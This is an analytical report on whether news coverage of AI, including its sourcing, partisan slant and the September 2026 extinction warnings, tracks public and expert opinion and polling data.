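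To tell these four apart, researchers would need monthly data for the same occupations on how much workers use AI, what experts forecast, how worried workers are, and how many layoffs companies attribute to AI. They could then test which of the four the news score moves with when the other three stay constant, and whether the score moves before it. If the score tracks AI use, it should rise when paralegals begin to use AI at work, even if no law firm has announced anything. If it tracks layoff announcements, it should jump after a large firm's press release and then fade as the release drops out of the two-year window. Repeating the test with each article's neutrality score replaced by a constant, and again with positive and negative articles counted separately, would show whether sentiment contributes anything.

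Bouquet and colleagues did not run such a test, but two of them later addressed part of the problem with a different method. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (May 2026) used news articles as evidence of what AI can do and ignored their tone. They warned that news can be too optimistic about technology and can report future potential rather than current practice.

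A larger version, *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), followed in November. The researchers used seven language models to assess whether AI could halve the time needed for each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs. They ran each model once without added context and once with it, including passages from news articles and research abstracts. They then compared the results with how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

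Adding the context raised the scores' correlation with Claude use across 756 occupations from 0.60 to 0.66. The order of occupations matched Claude use about equally well either way, with rank correlations of 0.69 and 0.70. The level of the scores changed much more, and the number of Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5 fell from 69 million to 39 million.

This can't be attributed to the news alone, because the context also included descriptions of the workplace and instructions to break each task into steps, and the researchers did not test these parts separately. Claude use is also an imperfect standard, since it comes from one company's customers, who do a lot of computer and office work.

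Even the 39 million figure depends on how much to count tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or visual abilities, and no data can settle that judgment. The figure ranges from 14 million if these tasks are excluded to 49 million if they are counted fully, so there is no single correct level of exposure to compare news sentiment with.

Employment figures are an uncertain standard for judging a news score, because researchers disagree about what the figures show. Karger and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not linked to whether firms had adopted generative AI. If the decline has another cause, a news score that predicted it perfectly would still not measure AI's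 threat to jobs.

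## Who is quoted in AI news

Reporters often learn about automation from company announcements, and in AI coverage generally they quote people from companies more than any other outside group. This could help explain why coverage has been more positive than public opinion, even if journalists have no strong views. Source selection could also hide what experts think if reporters tend to call specialists with unusual opinions.

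### Counts of quoted sources

The best-known count comes from a 2018 study of eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets, which Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry's new products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, and most of these were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry sources were nearly twice as common as academic ones and six times as common as government ones. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles.

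The summary describes the 33% as a share of articles, but a later Reuters Institute article describes it as a share of unique sources. A share of unique sources would understate the influence of anyone reporters quote repeatedly. The study's lead author, J. Scott Brennen, pointed out that news organisations had been cutting specialist science and technology reporting. A general reporter on a deadline may have few sources besides the press release and the executive it offers for interview.

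Product stories may be less dominant now. Lee and Park, in *Framing Generative AI* (2026), found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. But journalists still often quote people who work for companies. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% included people from universities, government and charities. Barakat also noticed that the Times called company insiders "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

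In 2025 a few executives got most of the attention. CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that chief executives made up 43% of the leading groups of commentators in its 12,000 articles. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman of OpenAI had 33% of the coverage and Elon Musk had 27%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which presents itself as the more safety-conscious company, had 4%. Altman and Musk have both warned that AI could threaten humanity, so executives are not always optimistic. But readers who mostly hear from two people will not learn how widely opinions vary.

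For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker twice counted the people quoted in AI news and found it harder than it sounds. They used articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Eleven trained coders identified 1,588 articles that interpreted AI in some way, for example as a boost to the economy or a moral problem, and recorded who was speaking each time.

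Journalists made 62.6% of the interpretations, so quotations are only part of what gives coverage its slant. Business people made 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, other experts 6.3% and politicians 3.2%.

The researchers then used software to find the names of people and organisations in the same newspapers' coverage and kept those that were the subject of a sentence. By this method, politicians had the largest share (32.8%) and journalists had only 14.6%. A sentence such as "The president landed in Geneva" adds a politician to the count even if the president never mentioned AI. (The paper says that the two methods' results do not differ significantly, but its own test statistic, 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom, implies that they do.)

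The two methods also differed on tone, with human coders classifying most interpretations about progress and the economy as positive and the software classifying most as negative. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the software's poor handling of context. A tone index that relies on similar software could be wrong about whether coverage is positive or negative overall.

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted how many articles in three American dailies cited each kind of source at least once. The table lists the counts together.

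| Study | What it counted | Companies | Academics or independent experts | Government or politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, UK, 2018 | Unique sources | 33% | about 17% | 5–6% |
| Zai and colleagues, four countries, 2020–2022 | Interpretations by people other than journalists | 36% | 31% (scientists only) | 9% |
| Vicsek and colleagues, US, 2021–2022 | Articles with at least one such source | 75% | 64% | 17% |
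| Barakat, New York Times, 2024 | People quoted | 67% | within the other 33% | within the other 33% |

Companies come first in every row, but the table can't show whether their share has grown. Vicsek and colleagues count the articles that quote each group, which makes companies look less dominant than Barakat's count of people quoted does. For example, if an article quotes four executives and one professor, executives are 80% of the people quoted, but the article counts once for each group.

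Critics appear much less often. Only eight of the 208 articles in Vicsek and colleagues' study cited an activist, although 32 cited a former employee of a technology company. One of these former employees was Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team until the company dismissed her.

### When only developers speak

Vicsek and colleagues also examined whether the choice of sources is associated with more positive articles. They studied 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Each article had to have AI as a subject of its headline or first paragraph. Three graduate students recorded whether each article put more weight on AI's benefits or its costs, which is closer to stance than to tone.

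Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. The researchers nevertheless call the coverage cautious, because it rarely made grand promises. Nine in ten articles focused on the present, more than half mentioned AI's limitations, and complaints that AI had fallen short of expectations were more common than hype. The few enthusiastic passages were often just a sentence or two from someone in industry. Only five articles mentioned fear of mass job losses.

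The balance depended heavily on who was quoted:

| Sources cited | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Those people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"People with a stake" include university researchers describing a system they are building. They may not earn anything from it, but they want it to work and may hope for funding. Quoting professors instead of executives would therefore not guarantee a more independent view.

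Suppose that reporters had added an outside source to each of the 52 articles in the first row, and that these articles had then resembled those in the second row. The share of all articles that were mainly about benefits would have been

(52 × 0.461 + 115 × 0.461 + 41 × 0.122) / 208 = 39%,

and the same calculation for costs gives 40%. The lead that benefits have over costs would disappear.

This calculation assumes that the sources cause the slant, but the slant may often determine the sources. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company that made the product, and one investigating a wrongful arrest calls the victim's lawyer. Adding a source to the launch story would not turn it into a story about a wrongful arrest. Journalists can also be critical without quoting a critic. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still emphasised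 costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

Overall, the balance of coverage also varied widely by newspaper. In the Journal, 58% of articles were mainly about benefits and 27% mainly about costs, compared with 29% and 50% in the Washington Post and 38% and 43% in the New York Times. Without the Journal, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles, the overall result would have been reversed, with 34% mainly about benefits and 46% mainly about costs.

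In Pew's November 2021 poll, about twice as many people were mainly concerned about AI as were mainly excited. The Post's articles had nearly the same ratio of costs to benefits (1.7 to one), while the Journal's had roughly the opposite. A newspaper's coverage can therefore come close to the level of public opinion, but identifying which newspaper does so requires a poll.

Articles that quoted independent specialists did not match expert opinion either. Among articles that cited a researcher or engineer from outside a company, 43% emphasised benefits and 34% emphasised costs. In Pew's 2024 survey, 56% of AI experts expected a positive effect on the country and 15% a negative one. The comparison is loose, because two years separate the articles from the survey and many of the articles must have quoted other people too. But it fits with the idea that reporters call academics partly for a second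 opinion on a company's claims, and so hear more criticism from them than a survey would find.

### Liberal and conservative outlets

The gap between the Journal and the other two dailies is consistent with a larger study. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere, 2023) found, in 7,840 articles, that liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones. The articles date from 25 May 2019 to 25 May 2021 and contain "artificial intelligence" or "algorithm", so they could include complaints about social media feeds. *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2023) lists the Guardian and the Daily Mail among the outlets, so the result covers Britain as well as the United States.

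The scores came from LIWC, the word-list program that Paluch later used, and run from 0 to 100, according to Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI*. Yi and colleagues tested whether concerns about social bias, privacy or unemployment explained the difference. Only concern that AI makes social biases worse accounted for it statistically. Liberal journalists may oppose AI more because they worry about discrimination, or articles about discrimination may contain more unpleasant words whatever the writer thinks of AI. For example, an article that praises an algorithm for reducing racism in mortgage lending could still get a low score.

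The study spans the year before and the year after George Floyd's death, and coverage of AI became more negative in the second year. The researchers suggest that the national debate about racism drew attention to biased algorithms. That is plausible, but the second year also included a presidential election and most of the pandemic's first year, which makes the effect of any one event hard to isolate.

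Something similar may happen in South Korea. *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?* (Chang, 2024) found that conservative outlets there focused on AI's positive side and its value for development.

### YouGov's partisan trend

Liberals have since become much more worried about AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026) reports the shares who were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity:

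| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The 19-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if each survey had included only 300 liberals, a difference of more than about eight points would be outside the usual margin of error. The 2023 figures are also close to the whole-population result in YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), a survey of 20,810 adults that April in which 46% were concerned.

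The partisan gap seems to be smaller for technology in general. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that some technology would end the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned (43%) as the public as a whole (41%).

Liberal outlets wrote more negatively about AI, and a few years later liberal Americans became more afraid of it. That order does not show that the coverage caused the fear, and some of the details count against that explanation.

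The articles Yi and colleagues analyzed had all been published by May 2021. If negative coverage had made liberals afraid of extinction, some difference should have been visible by 2023. But that year liberals were, if anything, slightly less concerned than conservatives, and the gap in fear appeared only later.

The coverage also dealt with a different risk from the YouGov question, which was about the end of humanity. Liberal outlets were more negative mainly because of concerns about social bias. In the six-country study of risk coverage, right-leaning outlets were the ones that tended to write about AI escaping human control. Someone could read ten articles about unfair hiring software and become angry at AI companies without becoming more afraid of extinction.

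Paluch found that the tone of liberal and conservative outlets did not diverge between 2018 and 2024. Because the trend was almost the same on both sides, it can't explain why fears rose by 19 points on one side and did not change on the other, although the outlets may have diverged after 2024.

Other causes are at least as plausible. Several technology executives became close to President Trump after the 2024 election, so liberals may have started to distrust AI because they distrusted its owners. People may also have changed how they describe their politics, in which case the liberals of 2026 are partly different people from those of 2023. Readers can also influence newspapers, since editors who know their subscribers worry about AI have a reason to publish more articles about its dangers.

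To test whether coverage influences beliefs, researchers could survey the same people several times, record what they read, and see whether those who read more negative coverage later became more worried than people who had started with the same views. Randomly assigning people to read different real articles for several weeks would be better, because it would rule out the possibility that worried people choose worrying news.

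### Scientists and the news on nuclear power

None of these studies asked the people in the articles whether their views were typical of their field. On two older subjects, researchers have compared the views in news coverage with those of scientists as a group.

The political scientists Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter surveyed scientists about nuclear power in *The Nuclear Energy Debate* (1982) and later work. They asked a random sample from American Men and Women of Science, a directory of working scientists, how the country should proceed with nuclear power, and received 741 replies.

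| Group | Proceed rapidly | Proceed slowly | Halt development or dismantle plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scientists | 53% | 36% | 10% |
| Specialists in energy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Specialists in nuclear subjects | 92% | 8% | 0% |

Nearly nine in ten scientists wanted development to continue, and support was higher among people with more relevant knowledge. Rothman and Lichter then analysed coverage in leading national media and concluded that much of it gave opponents far more prominence than they had among scientists, so a regular reader or viewer could easily have believed that experts were deeply divided.

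Whether to build more reactors, however, also depends on how people weigh a small chance of a serious accident against cheaper or cleaner power, and a physicist has no special authority on that. A newspaper could reasonably quote residents and campaigners who oppose a plant. It would mislead readers only if it presented their opposition as the usual view among specialists.

### Scientists and the news on climate change

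Climate change offers a cleaner test because the main question, whether human activity is warming the planet, is a factual one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined it in *Balance as Bias* (2004). They found 3,543 articles on global warming from 1988 to 2002 in the New York Times, the Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and drew a random sample of 636. They classified news articles by how they treated the human contribution:

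- 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were causing warming and the view that natural changes could explain it.
- 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution.
- 6% presented only the human contribution.
- 6% emphasised doubts about it.

The Boykoffs compared this with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. In the same year, the historian Naomi Oreskes checked 928 abstracts of scientific papers on climate change and found none that rejected the consensus that humans were causing much of the recent warming. Reporters had made a small minority look like half the field by following the normal rule of quoting both sides.

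A tone score would probably not have revealed the problem. An article that quotes one scientist on each side in measured language is neutral in tone, and one would expect careful reporting to score as neutral too.

For a 2019 paper in *Nature Communications*, Alexander Petersen, Emmanuel Vincent and Anthony Westerling compared 386 prominent contrarians, who dispute the mainstream view of climate change, with 386 highly cited climate scientists. They looked up both groups in about 200,000 research publications and about 100,000 English-language media articles. The scientists had far more publications and citations, but the contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles.

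When the researchers looked only at mainstream outlets, the contrarians' lead fell to 1%. The imbalance therefore looked huge or almost non-existent depending on which outlets were counted, although even equal visibility was generous to the contrarians given their scientific record. Some difference in media attention was also to be expected, because the contrarians were already known for their public statements, while the scientists were chosen for their citations. The counts may also include articles that criticise the contrarians they mention.

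### Why the climate test is harder to repeat for AI

In the climate studies, almost all the relevant scientists agreed, so an article that gave two views equal attention was misleading whichever list of climate scientists one used. Rothman and Lichter's result was similarly robust, since support for nuclear power was between 89% and 100% in all three groups.

AI experts hold no such consensus about risk. Suppose a researcher finds that 45% of the AI specialists quoted in the news put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 38% of respondents gave at least 10% when asked about extremely bad outcomes, and 51% did when asked about losing control of AI. The news would over-represent worried experts by nearly a fifth compared with the first figure (45/38 = 1.18), but under-represent them by about an eighth compared with the second (45/51 = 0.88). Both figures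 come from the same survey, so comparing the quoted specialists with AI safety leaders instead of published researchers could change the result much more.

Publication records are also less useful for measuring expert beliefs about AI risk than about climate change. A climate paper often states or assumes a cause of warming, so Oreskes could classify it. Readers usually can't tell from a paper on training an image classifier whether its authors expect AI to go well. Counting only papers about catastrophic risk would leave out most of the field and overrepresent people who take the subject seriously enough to write about it. Citations would identify influential researchers, but not what they believe.

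Experts disagree about AI risk, so it can be reasonable for an article to quote two sides. But pairing someone who predicts extinction with someone who finds the idea absurd may still misrepresent what experts believe. In the 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Reporters who look for a clear quote from each side will tend to leave these researchers out, making the debate seem more polarised than it is.

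A fairer test for AI would compare the whole range of views. Researchers could list everyone quoted as an AI expert in a sample of articles, ask them the questions from an existing expert survey, and compare their answers with those of the original respondents. They would have to decide whether to count each person once or once per quotation, since counting by quotation would let a few chief executives dominate the result. They would also have to keep executives separate from independent specialists. Executives may know more than anyone else about unreleased systems, but they might decline to give a probability of disaster, or choose one with investors and regulators in mind.

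## The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were risking everyone's lives, and within days human extinction was a major news story. This surge in coverage has a definite starting date, unlike the one after ChatGPT, which built up over months. At least five pollsters also published surveys of Americans by the end of September, which should make it easier to see whether beliefs moved with the news.

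### The sequence of events

*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied the next day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

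Coxon's post was not the only AI news that month. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) gives the order of the main events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Hubinger gives his estimate |
| 11 September | President Trump says he has no concerns about extinction, and soon afterwards calls such fears a hoax |
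| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower gains in AI capabilities, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorse the idea |
| 12 September | Coxon tells the BBC that people building AI are "genuinely frightened" |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar formally present their bill |

*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also published several blog posts expressing worry on the weekend before Coxon resigned. A mid-month poll therefore measures the response to all of these events, and comparing polls cannot isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation.

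Attention to AI risk rose after Coxon's post on X, which Newton reports had 159 million views within a few days. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes a surge in public attention, though it dates the post to 9 September, a day later than Stanciuc does. The view count doesn't show how many people read the post, because one person can account for several views. Many of the viewers also live outside the United States, and the figure doesn't cover newspapers or television, so it can't be compared with the article counts for 2023. To measure the surge on the same scale, researchers would have to count articles from a fixed set of outlets for several weeks before and after 8 September.

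### Experts' views before the warnings

The coverage probably changed much faster than expert opinion. Coxon and Hubinger were making their views public, and Hubinger wrote as if his were already common at Anthropic. His figure would hardly have shocked AI safety leaders, whose median estimate in February was 25% for a somewhat broader outcome by 2100.

Hubinger's estimate is far above what most other experts have said. In May and June, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even with rapid progress. Stanciuc's article points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, but a reader who still took him for a typical AI expert would have overestimated the risk that most experts see. A reader who also took the sudden coverage as a sign that experts had changed their minds would have been wrong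 about the direction of expert opinion too.

In the November survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This result may reflect the events of September, but the survey can't be compared directly with the 2023 survey.

### What the pollsters found

The London firm Public First conducted the first large poll, for Politico, questioning 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate, for a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half of respondents thought that AI leaders who talked about extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful.

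CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found more pessimism than optimism about AI. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but were optimistic about AI's contribution to science. They wanted companies to slow but not stop AI development.

A CNN poll followed on 24 September. According to The Yeshiva World's *AI ANXIETY* (2026), three quarters of Americans said the rapid growth of AI made them feel more fearful and concerned than hopeful and excited. Nearly nine in ten were more concerned than excited about the possibility of AI surpassing human intelligence.

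Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of respondents were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents harming it.

The last result is surprising because the month's most prominent warnings were about AI escaping human control, yet that wasn't most people's greatest fear. AI researchers in the 2024 UCL survey ranked their concerns in a similar order. But Quinnipiac offered only two choices, and without an earlier poll we can't tell whether the 33% was an increase from August.

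The polls also differ on how many Americans want AI development to stop. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was good enough and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Many people who want a slower pace presumably choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue. A journalist could report either 48% or 30% as the share of Americans who want a halt.

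### Comparisons between different questions

SmarterArticles concluded that the week of warnings "did move the numbers". Its evidence is the 63% in the Politico poll and an earlier survey by Yahoo News and YouGov. In that survey, from October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity.

The apparent rise of 10 points depends on treating "moderate risk" as equivalent to "somewhat likely". Someone who gives a disaster a one-in-ten chance could easily call the risk moderate but probably wouldn't call the disaster likely. If "significant risk" is the better match, the comparable figure from the Politico poll is 37%, and belief fell by 16 points. Both comparisons are weak evidence of a change in belief because the answers are worded so differently.

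Another poll from before the warnings shows how much the wording matters. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll | Dates | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
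| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

Read as a trend, the table shows fear of extinction halving over the winter and then more than doubling. The fall is hard to believe, because other measures of opinion about AI became more negative over the same period. Differences in wording and samples almost certainly explain most of the fall, and could explain most of the later rise. The Argument's poll covered registered voters rather than all adults. "Destroy humanity" may also suggest something less final than extinction, such as the end of life as we know it, and people can be concerned that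 something could happen while thinking it very unlikely.

News reports nevertheless described the September polls as evidence of change. The Express Tribune wrote that the Politico poll highlighted "growing public concern", and the headline of Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, implied a change with the word "Now". A single poll can't show growth, and "terrified" is a strong word for a majority that includes the 26% who saw a moderate risk.

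The CNN result could be misread in the same way. Pew had found in June that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, so 75% in September looks like a huge jump. But Pew lets people answer that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. If CNN's respondents had to choose a side, and 62% of Pew's middle group would have chosen concern, then

52% + 0.62 × 37% ≈ 75%,

and nobody need have changed their mind.

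Comparing two polls by the same organisation can be misleading if they ask about different things. In March, Quinnipiac found that 80% of Americans were concerned about AI. In September, it found that 73% were concerned about AI's threat to human survival. The lower figure doesn't show that the warnings reduced concern, because the September question was about a more specific threat.

### Questions asked in the same words

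Quinnipiac did repeat one question. It asks whether AI will do more good than harm, or more harm than good, in people's day-to-day lives. The September release and Quinnipiac University (2026), a list of past results, give three readings:

| Published | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

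After three weeks of warnings about extinction, the share expecting more harm was two points lower than in March. For the March poll, Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 adults between the 19th and the 23rd, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3.3² + 3.3²) ≈ 4.7 points.

The real change was therefore probably between a fall of about 7 points and a rise of about 3. This rules out a large increase in general pessimism between March and September, but not a small one. Pessimism could also have risen over the summer and then faded, or fallen over the summer until the warnings reversed the decline.

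The question's main weakness is its focus on day-to-day life. Someone who read Hubinger's post and came to fear extinction could still expect AI to be useful at work for the next few years. Monmouth's polls from 2015 and 2023 showed this pattern. Quinnipiac's result is good evidence that the warnings did not greatly change the public's overall judgment of AI, but weak evidence about fear of extinction.

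YouGov has a more suitable question about how concerned people are that AI could cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023; 1,989 adults) and 36% by the end of 2024 (MarketingProfs; 1,110 respondents). Later in 2025, YouGov reported that it had risen again after March.

The 10-point drop between April 2023 and the end of 2024 is too large to be chance. Over roughly the second half of that period, Pew's measure of general concern about AI stayed almost flat. Fear of extinction can evidently fade while people remain just as uneasy about AI overall. That fear may have been unusually high in April 2023 because a widely reported open letter the month before had called for a pause in AI development. If so, a poll taken a week after a burst of warnings could overstate how worried people will be a year later.

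The rise in concern among liberals that YouGov reported in September 2026 took place over three years, so it can't be attributed to Coxon and Hubinger. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) comes closest to direct evidence of a shift. It is based on a poll conducted for The Economist on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The title suggests that opinion did shift, but concern had been rising before September too, so the warnings can't explain all of the increase.

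The gap between the parties was smaller when the question was about the end of humanity. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters. Trump had spent the previous days dismissing the idea, so many of his voters either had not heard him or disagreed.

### Experiments with risk headlines

Polls taken before and after an event can't separate the effect of news coverage from the effects of everything else that happens at the same time. Comparing people who follow AI closely with those who don't can't show whether coverage causes concern, because people who are already worried may read more about AI. In YouGov's survey from the end of 2024, for example, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents.

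An experiment avoids both problems by randomly assigning the news that each participant sees. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments of this kind, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran with 10,800 participants in all. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. All then answered questions about how much various harms from AI concerned them.

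Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms, an effect some critics of extinction warnings had feared. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic ones.

This fits the September polls well. If headlines about extinction mainly raise fear of extinction, answers to a question about day-to-day life should not change much, and Quinnipiac found no change. The experiments also make it plausible that the warnings raised fear of extinction at least for a while, though no pair of September polls clearly shows this.

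The size of the effect in September is much harder to infer. Participants in an online experiment have to look at the headline, and they answer within minutes, before the feeling wears off. In ordinary life, many people never see the story. But a few headlines are also much less exposure than two weeks of television interviews. People outside an experiment also come across replies to the warnings. According to SmarterArticles, the Guardian's analysis on 9 September quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction from real issues. And by 2026 most people had already heard that AI might be dangerous, so one more warning may have affected them less than it would have affected someone new to the subject.

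### Whether opinion changed before the coverage did

Researchers had resigned from AI companies with similar warnings before, but had attracted little attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argues that this warning spread because events in 2026 had made people more receptive to it. Lambert cites, among other events, a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

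Lambert wrote this two days after the resignation and offers no data, but polls from before September support part of it. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup (2026) found a similar increase on a question about society in general, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. In a May poll for The Economist, 71% of Americans already thought AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Newton calls existential risk a former fringe obsession. It was a fringe topic of conversation, but nearly half of Americans told YouGov in April 2023 that they were concerned about it.

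If Lambert is right, editors and social media users spread the story because the public already distrusted AI, so some of the influence ran from opinion to coverage. A news index would then track public concern over several years, but a sudden jump in the index would not mean that concern had just jumped too.

The general balance of public opinion on AI worsened between April 2025 and March 2026, a period that began with AI coverage in gradual decline. Opinion then stayed about the same through the biggest burst of AI risk coverage in years. An analyst who counted articles about AI risk, or scored their tone, would probably have dated the change in opinion to the second week of September, at least half a year too late. The same counts or scores might have tracked fear of extinction better. Testing that would take frequent readings of YouGov's question on the end of the human race, ideally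 from a survey already under way on 8 September, so that researchers could compare people who answered just before the resignation with people who answered just after it.

Agenda-setting theory suggests looking instead at how important people consider AI as an issue. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters listed AI as one of their two top issues. Of the 27% who thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct, almost all (25% of voters) did not list it. AI could therefore become much more important to voters without any change in how dangerous they thought it was. In CNN's September poll, nearly two thirds of registered voters said AI and data centres would be extremely or very important to their vote for Congress. The two results are hard to compare because voters can call any number of issues very important but can list only two as their top ones. Many of the voters in CNN's poll may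 also have been thinking of their electricity bills.

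## How policymakers read opinion on AI

Some official figures on AI come from news articles. The best known is probably the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The monitor's purpose, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, is to track harm from AI in real time and supply evidence for policy. Politicians who use such figures also have to judge what voters and specialists think about AI, and they often rely on the news for that too.

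### A count of harms made from news

The monitor counts incidents and hazards. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as an injury, a breach of someone's rights, a disruption of critical infrastructure or damage to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms.

The articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into one "event". The OECD takes the events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, about 1,000 a day. Since November 2024 it has used language models to sort them:

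1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to involve no harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
2. The models then label each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and records details such as the type of harm. It works from three articles in different outlets, with preference for outlets that rank highly in their own country.
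4. Software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it counts as a new incident or hazard.

The OECD's monitor groups articles by event, so a crash that 300 newspapers report should count once, the same as a crash that only one local paper reports. This makes the monitor less sensitive than an article count to heavy coverage of a single story. But the OECD adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later ones are likely to end up as a separate event, so a lawsuit that returns to the news with each ruling could count several times.

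According to the overview, the process yields around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. One figure may be older, but the first is 1% of AI events and the second is 3%.

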